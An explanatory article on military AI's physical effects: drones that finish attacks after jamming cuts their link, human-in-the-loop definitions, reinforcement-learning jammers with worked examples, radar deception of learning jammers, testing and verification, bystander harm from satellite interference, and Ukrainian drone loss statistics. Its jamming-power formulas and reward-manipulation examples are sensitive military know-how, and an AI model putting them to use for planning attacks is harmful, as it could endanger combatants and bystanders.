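# Physical effects of military AI: jamming, strikes, control and verification

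## How software causes physical effects in war

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to draft reports, translate messages and sort images. They also use it to run machines, including radio jammers, drones, missiles and fighter jets. When AI runs a machine, its output is a movement, a radio transmission or an explosion, and a mistake may hurt someone before anyone notices it. The vocabulary for these systems comes from both control engineering and military doctrine, and a single drone flight can illustrate most of it.

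A pilot is flying a small attack drone over the front in Ukraine from more than ten kilometres away, steering by the picture from its camera. The picture fails when the drone is 300 metres from an enemy vehicle, a distance it will cover in 12 seconds at 25 metres per second. What happens in those 12 seconds, and who decided it?

What a drone does after losing its link to the pilot depends on what its builders put on board. A drone with no guidance system flies on and will most likely miss. A drone with the Ukrainian TFL-1 module can finish the attack, because the module steers the final 400 to 500 metres itself, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. A drone could also carry software that searches for something to attack, even if the pilot hadn't picked a target. Someone on the ground who sees a vehicle hit can't tell from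 the strike whether the pilot or the software selected it.

### Basic terms

Engineers call such a drone a cyber-physical system. *Cyber-physical systems*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, applies the term to systems whose behaviour depends on both their computing and their physical parts. The parts include sensors, networks, computers and actuators (the motors and valves that turn commands into movement). Software reads the sensors and drives the machinery, so an error in the code can have physical effects.

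In military usage, "fires" means using weapons or other systems to create a lethal or nonlethal effect on a target. *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for the radio spectrum, classes electromagnetic attack as "a form of fires", so using a transmitter to jam an enemy radio counts as fires.

Jamming uses radio energy to drown out a signal a receiver needs. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver takes for the real one, such as a false satellite position. A drone's software can usually detect the loss of a signal, but a false position is harder to notice because the readings continue and look normal. In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen judged that Russian forces in Ukraine were far more effective at jamming drone control links with broadband noise than at systematically spoofing them.

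An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is close to the Pentagon's definition and to the one a UN expert group provisionally agreed on in November 2024; the Congressional Research Service (2025) compares the two. Both depend on what the person does, not on how sophisticated the software is, so a fairly simple machine can qualify. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) counts it as arguably autonomous. The same article warns that the term has no settled meaning and that companies describe their products in whatever terms help them win contracts.

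### The feedback loop

Nobody can correct the path of a thrown stone. A guided drone corrects its own path many times a second, by going round a loop:

1. Sense: the camera and other instruments take a reading.
2. Estimate: software works out from the reading where the drone is, where the target is and how both are moving.
3. Decide: software computes the next command, which is all that "decide" means here.
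4. Act: the motors change speed and the drone moves.

The camera now has a different view, and the loop starts again. When a pilot flies by video, the pilot does the estimating and deciding.

Machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, is most often used in the estimating step. Ukrainian officials describe two such uses in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). The drones compare roads, rivers and terrain with stored satellite images to work out their position without satellite navigation, and near the end of the flight they identify military equipment in the video. A trained program can also be used in the deciding step, to choose a manoeuvre, a jamming signal or a target. The rest of the software may be ordinary code. For example, once a tracker has located a vehicle in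 the picture, a short steering rule can keep the drone pointed at it.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that AI was used for recognition, tracking and navigation, in systems that typically did not find, select and engage targets on their own. A possible exception, cited by Just Security, is the V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous in 2025 and that can reportedly do all three without an operator.

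The position of the learned component in the loop matters because errors in one step affect the next. If a recognition program labels a tractor as a tank, the steering code will accurately steer the weapon into the tractor, and an engineer who tests only the steering code will find no fault.

Delay is the other source of error, because the drone keeps moving while each step runs. At 25 metres per second, it travels 2.5 metres during a lag of 0.1 seconds and 7.5 metres during a lag of 0.3 seconds. A target that crosses the drone's path adds its own movement to the error. Late corrections can also make the flight unstable, because the control loop keeps correcting an error that is already gone and so creates a new one in the opposite direction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for cyber-physical systems has a separate technical annex on timing.

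For a piloted drone, the lag includes delays from the camera, the radio link in both directions and the pilot's reactions. Moving the whole control loop on board removes the radio delay and the reaction time, but it also removes the pilot from the loop.

### Why the link fails close to the target

A jammer works only on receivers, as GlobalSpec's *EW 102*, an extract from a textbook on electronic warfare, explains using the example of a drone. The location of the receiver therefore matters. The pilot's steering commands go to a receiver on the drone, and the drone's video goes to a receiver at the pilot's station.

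Radio power thins out with the square of the distance: twice as far away, a receiver picks up a quarter as much. The engineering lesson *Objective 3.10* compares jamming to two people who talk to you at the same volume, one of them right beside your ear. The jamming-to-signal ratio, J/S, is the jammer's power at the receiver divided by the power of the wanted signal there. With equal antennas it comes to:

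J/S = (jammer power / transmitter power) × (transmitter distance / jammer distance)²

Suppose a pilot's 1-watt control transmitter is 10 kilometres from the drone, and a 10-watt jammer is 1 kilometre from the drone. The power ratio is 10. The distance ratio is also 10, and its square is 100. The jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) is the product of 10 and 100, or 1,000, so the jamming arrives a thousand times stronger than the command. Engineers usually express this ratio in decibels, as ten times its base-10 logarithm, which gives 30 decibels.

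Now put the jammer beside the target, 11 kilometres from the pilot, and follow the drone along the straight line between them.

| Drone's distance from the pilot | Drone's distance from the jammer | J/S on the control link | In decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 10 km | 0.1 | −10 |
| 10 km | 1 km | 1,000 | 30 |
| 10.7 km | 300 m | about 12,700 | 41 |

Neither transmitter has changed. The drone has flown away from its pilot and towards the jammer, and both movements raise the ratio, so the link tends to fail in the last part of the flight, when the pilot needs it most. (A jammer that protects an aircraft against radar has the opposite problem, and loses its advantage as it gets closer.)

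Even with a high ratio, the jammer has to be on the right frequency. Many radios hop between frequencies in a pattern that only the two ends know. The US military's SINCGARS radio does so more than 100 times a second, between 30 and 88 megahertz. If a drone's control link hops over 100 channels and the jammer cannot follow, the jammer has to spread its 10 watts over all of them. That leaves 0.1 watts in each channel and reduces the ratio from 1,000 to 10. A jammer that could predict the next channel could put all 10 watts there and bring the ratio back to 1,000.

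The video link differs because its receiver is with the pilot, 11 kilometres from the jammer, so the jammer gains nothing from being near the target. With a 1-watt video transmitter on the drone, J/S at the pilot's station in the final 300 metres is about 9.5, far below 12,700. Yet Schwennesen found video to be the acute weakness on both sides, and reported that interference with control links had not broken Ukraine's small-drone fleet. Countermeasures probably explain part of the difference, and the ground explains some of it too. The line-of-sight range between two antennas grows with the square root of their heights, so a drone that dives from 100 metres to 1 metre keeps only a tenth of the range its height had added. Video that fails at 300 metres may therefore have been jammed or blocked by a low hill.

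### Where the person stands

Writers on these weapons distinguish three roles for a person. The names in the middle column come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) and Just Security.

| What the person does | Common name and Pentagon category | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms each attack | In the loop; semi-autonomous | No attack |
| Supervises, with a veto | On the loop; operator-supervised | The attack goes ahead |
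| Is absent after launch | Out of the loop; autonomous | The attack goes ahead and nobody can stop it |

The right-hand column shows what happens when the radio link is lost. A drone that needs a pilot's confirmation will not attack once the enemy has cut the link. A supervised drone will still attack unless its builders programmed it to stop when it loses the signal, so jamming can leave it operating unsupervised mid-flight.

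The categories are also less firm than they look in the table. The Pentagon counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a "specific target group" for it, such as a particular formation of tanks. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks in the area, since a person approved the formation as a target but nobody has looked at the individual tank a drone would hit.

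How the user sets up a machine matters as much as what it can do. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, as having an operator on the loop. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator of this same aircraft must still make the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop.

It therefore helps to ask when the last human decision occurred instead of asking for a label. This is the last moment when a person could have chosen, confirmed or stopped the physical effect. Suppose the pilot of the drone in Ukraine had marked the vehicle before the picture failed. If the control link still worked, the pilot could perhaps have called off the attack even without the picture. If the video and control links failed together, the last human decision came 12 seconds before impact, and whoever switched on the jammer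 helped to set that time. For a drone that searches by itself with no link, the last human decision is the launch, which may have happened an hour earlier.

Official language can obscure this difference. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) says this does not mean a human in the loop, and that a person can meet the requirement by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* nevertheless quotes a Pentagon official as saying that a human operator "has always been in the loop". Both accounts can be true only if the official counts the decision to launch as being "in the loop".

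Software can also shape a decision before a person makes it. A decision-support system finds targets, ranks them or matches them with weapons for people who then decide. An officer who approves a target from the system's list makes the last human decision, but did not choose what was on the list. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this software should be treated as a weapon system in its own right.

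### Two meanings of verification

The Joint Chiefs' glossary entry for "verification" gives two meanings. In arms control, it means any action, including inspection, that establishes whether a party complies with agreed measures. In computer modelling, it means establishing that a model matches its developer's description and specifications.

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what its users need in real conditions. A tracking module might pass verification by holding a marked vehicle in view for as long as its specification requires, but fail validation because it loses the vehicle in smoke and snow at the front. Diplomats use "verification" for a different task, better called compliance checking, which is to establish from outside whether a state or an army keeps to a rule about its weapons.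 A drone can pass every engineering test and still break such a rule, or keep to the rule and work badly. Compliance is also harder to observe. An inspector who takes apart an Altius drone will find that it can run a mission alone, but will learn little about whether its operators let it do so.

### Why physical effects are harder to control

Someone who reads a wrong answer on a screen can doubt it and delete it, but an explosion cannot be undone. Jamming ends when the operator switches off the transmitter, but it can still have permanent consequences, such as an aircraft crashing in the meantime.

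Physical effects also reach people who have nothing to do with the system, such as those who live near a target and may not know that the software exists. A jammer affects any receiver in range that is tuned to its frequency, including those used by its own side and by rescue services. The Joint Chiefs therefore keep a list of "TABOO" frequencies, including international distress channels, that US forces must never deliberately jam.

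Opponents also change the conditions on purpose, so last month's test results may not hold once they have seen the weapon in use. The Pentagon's first policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012, listed causes of "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things that the operators did not mean to hit. The list, published by the Federation of American Scientists, included jamming, spoofing and decoys as well as coding errors and human error.

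In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) argues that military AI brings no new kinds of vulnerability, but that the consequences are different. That seems right about the vulnerabilities themselves, since people jammed radios and built decoys long before machine learning. But Kunertova also observes that speed can work against the user, and that in complex systems enemy interference becomes hard to tell from ordinary failure. The pilot with the dead screen has both problems, because only 12 seconds are left and the pilot can't tell whether the cause is a jammer, a hill or a loose antenna.

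The US government argued in a 2018 paper that automatic identification and tracking can make strikes more accurate and spare civilians. Guidance that keeps a drone on the right vehicle for the last 300 metres is plausibly safer for civilians and more accurate than letting the drone fall wherever it loses its signal. This benefit depends on the software estimating the target correctly, which the enemy is trying to prevent.

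To judge a particular weapon or incident, an investigator needs answers to five questions:

- What did the system sense, including anything false that an enemy fed into it?
- What did the software decide, and what had people already decided for it?
- What happened physically? Armies call their own attempt to find out battle damage assessment, and they have reason to publish the hits and keep quiet about the misses.
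- When could a person last have stopped it, and what did that person know at the time?
- How could anyone have checked the system, by tests before its use or from logs, video and wreckage afterwards?

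## Jammers that choose their own signals

A radar transmits pulses and picks up their echoes. An aircraft within its range can protect itself with a jammer, which either hides the echo in noise or sends back altered copies of the radar's pulses so that false targets appear on the screen. The better choice depends on the type of radar and what it is doing at that moment. A bad choice can be worse than not jamming, because the transmission may reveal an aircraft that the radar had not yet found.

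Air forces have traditionally chosen their jamming signals on the ground, well before a flight. Intelligence staff record foreign radars, specialists describe each one in a threat library, and engineers attach a prepared response to each entry. In flight, the software only has to find the right entry. Suppose one entry describes a radar at 9.1 gigahertz that sends 1,000 pulses a second, each one microsecond long (these figures are invented). When the aircraft's receiver measures pulses close to those values, the jammer transmits the stored response.

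This lookup works well against a radar with one mode and a few fixed combinations of settings, according to *Jamming Strategy Optimization through Dual Q-Learning Model against Adaptive Radar*. Modern radars search the sky in one mode, follow a target in another, and can change their pulses within each mode. If the radar in the example moves to 9.4 gigahertz and sends three-microsecond pulses, the software finds no entry, or it finds the entry for another radar and transmits the wrong response.

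Armies also avoid transmitting some modes in peacetime so that foreign receivers don't record them. The library is therefore unlikely to contain these wartime reserve modes, and the first recording of one may come from an aircraft under attack. Specialists then have to get the recording home, analyse it, write a response, test it and send out the update. Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023), in *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a study from the think tank RAND, found that the US Air Force had designed its reprogramming system for much slower updates than it now needs. They concluded that a new response to the most advanced threats has to be ready within seconds to minutes.

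### From pulse to response

Cognitive electronic warfare is jamming, and protection against jamming, by systems that learn from what they sense and from the results of their own actions. Karen Haigh, a consultant who has worked on such systems at several US defence companies and co-wrote a textbook on them, uses "cognitive" only for systems that keep learning after deployment. In JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), a trade journal's account of a podcast interview, she contrasts them with the fixed model that scans luggage at an airport. By her definition, a jammer that uses machine learning but stops learning once deployed is not cognitive.

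A learning jammer works through six steps:

1. Detect: the receiver picks pulses out of the background and measures each one's frequency, length, power and so on.
2. Sort: software works out which pulses come from the same transmitter. If pulses arrive at 0, 400, 1,000, 1,100, 1,800 and 2,000 microseconds, one radar with a pulse every 1,000 microseconds could account for three of them, and another with a pulse every 700 microseconds for the other three.
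3. Classify: software names the radar and its mode, or flags the signal as unknown.
4. Choose: software selects a response.
5. Judge the effect: software compares the change it predicted in the radar's behaviour with the change it measures.
6. Update: software adjusts its estimates of which response works against what.

The "unknown" flag in the third step is harder to build than it sounds, because a trained model gives an answer for any input, including signals from a radar unlike any in its training data. Engineers therefore have to add a separate check on whether the answer is reliable.

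The fourth step is hard because there are so many options. According to Haigh (2026), in *Cognitive RF Systems*, a single radio transceiver has more than 1,000 controllable settings. Even if each had only two positions, the number of combinations would have at least 302 digits, and nobody could test them all or prepare one for every situation.

The last step is difficult because deep neural networks normally need many examples, and an aircraft may meet a reserve mode only once. As Haigh puts it, "Rare modes may be lethal before we have multiple observations". She proposes training the large network before the mission, freezing it, and retraining only a small final part in flight, with known physics built in to make up for missing data.

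These jammers choose signals too fast for a person to take part. Modern jammers can find a radar's frequency within tens of nanoseconds, according to *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2026). The last human decision about a particular signal is therefore to switch the jammer to automatic, or an earlier one about which signals the software may use.

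### Learning from reward

Researchers usually treat steps four to six as reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and keeps a running score of how well each one turned out. The software's current situation is called the state, and the number that measures an action's result is called the reward. *GA-Dueling DQN Jamming Decision-Making Method for Intra-Pulse Frequency Agile Radar*, for example, defines the state as the frequency of the radar's pulse, the action as the jammer's transmission frequency, and the reward as the jamming-to-signal ratio.

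A toy version needs only two radar modes, search and track, and three responses: noise, false targets and silence. The jammer earns 1 point if the radar is in search mode after its response and loses 1 if the radar is in track mode. Any transmission costs another 0.2 points for power and exposure. The software keeps one value for each pair of mode and response, starting at zero, and corrects it after every round:

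new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next mode − old value)

The learning rate α sets how far a single result moves the value. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count compared with the one just received. With α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, five rounds might go like this:

| Round | Radar mode | Response | Next mode | Reward | New value of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
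| 1 | Track | Noise | Track | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| 2 | Track | False targets | Search | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Search | Silence | Track | −1 | −0.32 |
| 4 | Track | False targets | Search | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | Search | Noise | Search | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In round 3 the result is −0.32 rather than −0.5 because the radar moved into a mode for which the software already had a promising response, with a value of 0.4. After round 5 the software would use false targets against a tracking radar and noise against a searching radar.

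The software has never tried false targets on a searching radar, though, and they might work better. Designers therefore make it choose at random some of the time, often at the start of training and rarely at the end. Random choices are harmless in a simulator, but in a real aircraft a bad one could endanger the crew.

### What the simulations measured

Tang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Q-learning and Policy Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning Method to Decision Making*, simulated an anti-ship missile with a radar in its nose and a ship with three kinds of noise jamming. The software chose which kind to run and had to keep each one on for at least five seconds. Its reward grew with the missile's errors in distance, speed and angle, and also if the ship started jamming late, since an early start exposes the ship. The trained software jammed 18% more efficiently than conventional methods and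 picked the best action 92% of the time.

Those numbers deserve little weight. The missile's radar has a pulse length of 100 nanoseconds in one table and 10 microseconds in another, a hundredfold difference, and Tang and colleagues write that the experiment needs fuller documentation. A bigger problem is that the reward uses the missile's true measurement errors, which are available in a simulator but would not be available to a real ship.

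*Dynamic Jamming Policy Generation for Netted Radars Using Hybrid Policy Network* (2025), from a group in Xi'an, sets a harder task. One jammer escorts an aircraft past several linked radars, and the software decides which radars to jam and how to divide its power among them. The network switches from search to track when three out of four successive attempts detect the aircraft. If it then reaches a third mode, in which it guides a weapon, the jammer has lost. In search mode, preventing detection counts for 80% of the measure of success and spoiling the position estimate for 20%. In track mode the weights swap. The trained policy learned faster and used less power than the baseline methods. But here too the software receives information that an enemy would never provide, namely the full state of every radar.

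Simulated signals are another weak point. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), which deals with attacks on learning radars, used 1,000 simulated examples of each of ten jamming types because real engagement data is secret. Software trained on such data learns signals generated by formulas, and it is still unclear how well it copes with reflections from hills, worn transmitters or a crowded radio band.

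Simulated opponents also tend to follow fixed rules, while real radars are starting to learn too. Liu and colleagues divide each radar pulse into short pieces and choose a frequency for each, so jamming works only on pieces where the jammer's frequency matches the radar's. In one of their examples, the radar uses frequency offsets of 6, 14, 14 and 22 megahertz and the jammer uses 6, 6, 14 and 14, so the first and third pieces are jammed. After each pulse, the radar measures how clear its echo was and adjusts the probability of using each frequency pattern.

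They prove that the radar's total shortfall against the best fixed strategy grows roughly with the square root of the number of pulses. Leaving out constants, the shortfall is 100 after 10,000 pulses and 1,000 after a million, so the average per pulse falls from 0.01 to 0.001. In simulation, their radar also learned faster than reinforcement-learning methods. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion*, instead trained a radar to recognise the type of jamming first and then pick a waveform against it. The reward was 30 for escaping noise jamming completely and −100 for being covered by it. A jammer trained only against fixed rules may do badly against either radar.

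### Why the radar wins at short range

However well it chooses, a jammer has limited power. For an aircraft that carries its own jammer, the jamming-to-signal ratio at the radar is:

J/S = 4πR²PjGj / (PtGtσ)

- R is the distance between the aircraft and the radar, in metres.
- Pj is the jammer's power, in watts.
- Gj is the gain of the jammer's antenna, meaning how strongly it concentrates power towards the radar.
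- Pt is the radar's transmitter power, in watts.
- Gt is the gain of the radar's antenna.
- σ (sigma) is the aircraft's radar cross-section, in square metres, a measure of how strongly it reflects the radar's pulses.

The formula comes from dividing the jamming power at the radar by the echo power. Jamming travels one way, like the signals on a drone's control link, so it weakens with the square of the distance. The radar's signal travels out and back, so its echo weakens with the fourth power. Dividing the two leaves a factor of R² in the numerator. The simple form assumes that the radar uses one antenna for sending and receiving, and that all the jamming falls within the frequencies the radar receives.

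This example assumes a 1-million-watt radar with an antenna gain of 1,000, an aircraft with a cross-section of 10 square metres, and a 100-watt jammer with a gain of 1.

| Distance | J/S | In decibels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 1,257 | 31 |
| 50 km | 314 | 25 |
| 10 km | 12.6 | 11 |
| 2.8 km | 1 | 0 |
| 1 km | 0.13 | −9 |

As the aircraft approaches from 100 kilometres to 10, the jamming at the radar becomes 100 times stronger, but the echo becomes 10,000 times stronger. The echo eventually stands out again, which engineers call burn-through. If this radar can detect an echo when the jamming is 12.6 times as strong, burn-through happens at 10 kilometres. Ten times the jamming power would reduce that only to 3.2 kilometres, because the distance shrinks with the square root of the power. An aircraft that reflects a tenth as much would reduce it by the same amount with no extra power.

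Learning doesn't change any of these quantities, but a jammer that can predict the radar's frequency doesn't have to spread its power across several. Spreading the 100 watts over ten frequencies would increase the burn-through range from 10 kilometres to 32.

False targets depend less on raw power. They have to resemble a real echo closely enough for the radar's software to accept them, and the formula can't predict whether they will.

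### The jammer cannot see the radar's screen

Every learning jammer needs a reward, but only the enemy can measure the true reward directly. The radar in the work by Liu and colleagues can measure the quality of its own echo after each pulse, while a jammer can only infer what happened from the radar's later pulses.

A jammer can judge its effect indirectly, from changes in the radar's behavior. A radar that has lost a target may go back to searching, raise its power or change frequency. *A Two-Stage Optimization Framework for Radar Jamming Effectiveness Evaluation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tracks five properties of the radar's pulses (carrier frequency, bandwidth, length, repetition rate and peak power) and sorts the apparent effect of the jamming into levels. On simulated data, the method got the level right 98.7% of the time and processed 4,000 samples in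 0.36 seconds.

When two cases fall into the same level, a second stage gives each a finer score. With random noise in half the data, these scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the reference scores, which were the standard method's own results on clean data. The standard method's correlation under the same noise was 0.36. The experiment shows that the scoring holds up under noise, but not whether a high score means that a radar has lost its target. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge assuming fairly stable radar behaviour, which may not hold for radars that adapt.

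A radar's behaviour can be misleading even when nobody intends to deceive. The radar may return to search mode because its crew had finished with the target, or because a hill blocked its view. It may also lose the target while the missile battery is still tracking it. The linked radars in the Xi'an simulation declare a detection when a minimum number of them confirm it. If that minimum is two, jamming two of four radars doesn't prevent detection as long as the other two detect the aircraft. A battery might also follow the aircraft with an infrared camera, which transmits nothing for a jammer to detect.

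Deliberate deception is worse. Suppose jamming works half the time, and the radar returns to search mode in 90% of cases when jamming works and 10% when it fails. If the jammer detects a return to search mode, the probability that jamming worked is then 90%. If the enemy programs the radar to imitate search mode in 60% of the cases where jamming fails, that probability drops to 60%. If the radar does so in 90% of failures, the probability is 50%, the same as before the observation.

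When a learning jammer misreads such a signal, it stores the mistake. In the toy example, noise against a tracking radar had a value of −0.6. If the radar responds to noise by faking a switch back to search mode, the software records a reward of 0.8 and the value rises to 0.28. If nothing else in the table changes, a second fake raises it to 0.72, above the 0.6 for false targets, and the jammer then favors noise even though it doesn't work.

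Two papers have studied how a radar could mislead an opponent. In *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022), the radar departs slightly from its best settings so that an opponent cannot work out what it is optimising. In numerical examples, small departures caused a lot of confusion. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Jamming Decision-Making* (2026) studies how to mislead a jammer that learns. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology trained a stand-in for the jammer's software on examples of its behaviour, then used it to find small changes to the radar's pulses that would lead the real jammer to make bad decisions. The changes stayed within what a radar can physically transmit, and they improved the radar's detection of targets under jamming.

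A radar that departs from its best settings to deceive a jammer loses some performance, and one that imitates search pulses may track its target less accurately. This limits how often an enemy will use deception, although a battery with another sensor on the target loses little by it.

In the interview with JED, Haigh recommends countering manipulated data by training on data that is as diverse as possible, though she grants that no system is foolproof against an adversary. Diverse data should help a classifier tell radars apart, but it helps less with the reward, because a radar that imitates search mode well can emit the same pulses as one that is actually searching.

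### Estimating and testing the effect

Armies had trouble measuring the effect of jamming long before jammers could learn. For bombs and missiles, by contrast, the US military has a group, founded in 1968, that predicts what a weapon will do to a target and collects strike reports and video to check the predictions. *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, a report by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) on the 2025 fiscal year, says the group's tools supported more than 500 strike packages that year.

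The equivalent for jamming, Joint Electronic Attack Prediction, was still in development. It is meant to help planners estimate how US jamming affects enemy transmitters and how interference affects US guided weapons. In 2025 its developers updated their data on radar cross-sections, the σ in the formula above, and began connecting the tool to more detailed simulations. Units that needed an estimate had to ask specialists at home, and DOT&E expects this to continue until units receive a longer-term product.

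Such a tool can be accurate about power and distance and still be wrong about a particular radar, whose software the modellers have never seen. Its predictions are also harder to check than predictions about a bomb, which can be corrected using strike video. Jamming leaves no visible damage, and an aircraft may return safely because the jammer worked, because the radar crew was poorly trained or because no missile was fired.

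Testers normally approve a finished product, but a jammer that learns keeps changing after approval. Haigh therefore proposes testing the learning process instead of the trained model. Testers would measure how many examples the system needs, how quickly it adapts, how well it handles unexpected conditions, and whether it can detect when its own estimates are unreliable.

The Pentagon's research agency DARPA is paying for a large computer that could help test such jammers. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (2025) describes the computer, called the Digital Radio Frequency Battlespace Emulator, which creates a virtual radio environment where several radars and jammers can react to one another with delays of microseconds. Testers could start many copies of a jammer there and give each a different history of opponents, some of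 which should fake their behaviour. They could then look at the worst results as well as the average.

Even if a jammer completes 300 independent trials without a serious failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1%. That bound applies only to opponents like those in the trials, and jammers learn in the field so that they can deal with different ones.

### Should a jammer learn in the field?

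One response is to forbid jammers from learning after deployment. Europe's aviation safety agency limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models that developers freeze before approval. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It is doubtful whether a self-protection jammer counts as an autonomous weapon, but the same reasoning applies. Test results lose their value when the software changes, an enemy can influence what it learns, and after an accident investigators would have to work out which version was running at the time.

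Haigh thinks delay is the greater danger. A frozen jammer that meets an unknown radar will repeat a failing response for as long as the radar stays on. She told JED that she wants a system to conclude "that didn't work – do something else next time". She thinks procurement rules, contracting timelines and barriers between the armed services hold the technology back more than gaps in the science do. Her example is a NATO standard for sharing observations of the radio spectrum in real time, which the United States has largely failed to adopt and many American practitioners have never heard of.

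Haigh is a consultant in this field and has a professional interest in its adoption, but the complaint about sharing is specific and plausible. It is weaker as an argument for learning in flight. She also told JED that armed forces have lagged in monitoring whether their intended effects occur. Without that monitoring, faster procurement would field jammers that learn from unreliable rewards.

There are options between banning learning and leaving it unrestricted. Software could switch among responses that testers have already approved and record what it observes for specialists to examine after the flight. It could also update its estimates in flight and return to the approved version before the next mission. Haigh recommends small steps, starting with better assessment of the situation and adding adaptive decisions and learning later. For now, choosing from an approved list looks safer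 against a radar that can fake its behaviour, because a deceived jammer could at worst use the wrong approved signal.

### From BLADE to 2026

The idea predates the current interest in AI. In 2010 DARPA began Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), with Lockheed Martin handling the original research. The programme targeted radio links, including battlefield radios and the mobile phones used to set off roadside bombs. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, the system was meant to detect and characterise a new signal, learn to jam it and assess in the field whether the jamming had worked. Units were to share information, and the network was meant to improve as more joined.

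Two years later DARPA started Adaptive Radar Countermeasures, or ARC, which applied the approach to programmable radars with unknown behaviour. BAE Systems developed algorithms for airborne use. Leidos also wrote software and worked with Exelis, now part of L3Harris, to build it into systems that protect aircraft.

The RAND study examined how to get from such projects to working aircraft, using four technology case studies of what reprogramming in flight would need. Vedula and colleagues recommended more computing power on board, software made of small parts that engineers can replace separately, better collection and sharing of data, and updates to the threat data of aircraft already in a war zone. Policy and training would also have to change. They described continuing roles for the organisation that maintains the library, and did not propose abolishing the library itself. Keeping it makes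 sense because a jammer that recognises a radar can use a known response at once, and needs to learn new responses only for unfamiliar radars.

Public sources up to mid-2026 give clearer evidence of parts of such a system working than of the whole. In 2024 the US Air Force gave the Southwest Research Institute $6.4 million to develop algorithms that group millions of radar pulses and pick out signals missing from threat libraries. Northrop Grumman is working on machine learning that finds very faint signals. Both efforts address the first three steps (detecting, sorting and classifying), where engineers can check the results against known signals.

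Since 2024 the US Army has issued a limited number of soldiers with a backpack system that locates and jams signals, but Military & Aerospace Electronics does not describe the system as able to learn. A vehicle-mounted system from Pacific Defense uses AI for rapid reprogramming. The magazine wrote in December 2025 that some tools had gone out for testing and evaluation, but that full operational use of complete cognitive systems "has not happened yet". In June 2026 Haigh still presented such systems as a vision. Secret programmes may be further along. Chinese universities publish a great deal on the subject, but published simulations are poor evidence of what equipment any air force uses.

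### Harm to bystanders

On 17 June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, the oil tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided and caught fire in the Gulf of Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz. The coast guard of the United Arab Emirates evacuated 24 people from the *Adalynn*. Interference with satellite navigation had been heavy for days, and the maritime data company Windward counted about 970 affected ships a day. Two days before the collision, ship-tracking data had shown the *Front Eagle* on land in Iran.

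It is uncertain whether the interference caused the collision. The UAE's energy ministry blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. In the dark, in one of the world's busiest shipping lanes, a crew whose display shows a false position can still use radar and look out of the window, but it has more to check and less time to do so.

Nothing in the public accounts suggests that AI played a part, and this kind of interference doesn't need it. Navigation satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away and their signals arrive extremely weak, so a simple transmitter on the coast can drown them out over a wide area.

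A learning jammer might do less harm of this sort, since it could put its power on one radar's frequency and leave the rest of the band alone, but only if its designers made that a goal. The reward in the toy example has no term for bystanders, and adding one is difficult. A ship's satellite receiver transmits nothing, so the jammer can't detect the receiver or tell when it has lost its signal, and the software couldn't learn to spare it by trial and error. To protect such receivers, people have to set limits in advance, such as the US military's TABOO list, and the software must have no way to change them.

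## Ukrainian drones that finish an attack after jamming cuts the link

By 2024, ordinary noise jamming, which uses no machine learning, was bringing down a large share of Ukraine's small attack drones. Most of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, cheap quadcopters that a pilot steers into the target while watching the camera feed through goggles. Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, a government programme for defence start-ups, said in July 2024 that the share of FPV drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. In most units, 30 to 50 percent of the drones hit their targets, and for new pilots the rate was as low as 10 percent. A drone that loses its pilot's signal either drops to the ground or keeps flying straight, according to Kyiv Post, which reported his remarks.

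In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) counts how one drone team's flights ended. The former Slovak officer served with the team for six months in 2024 and 2025, in one of the Donbas sectors with the heaviest fighting.

| Outcome | Per 100 flights |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43 |
| Hit the target but did not explode | about 10 |
| Lost to Russian jamming | 31 |
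| Lost to Ukrainian jamming that nobody had announced | about 3 |
| Lost to interference from another drone | at least 3 |
| Other causes | up to 10 |

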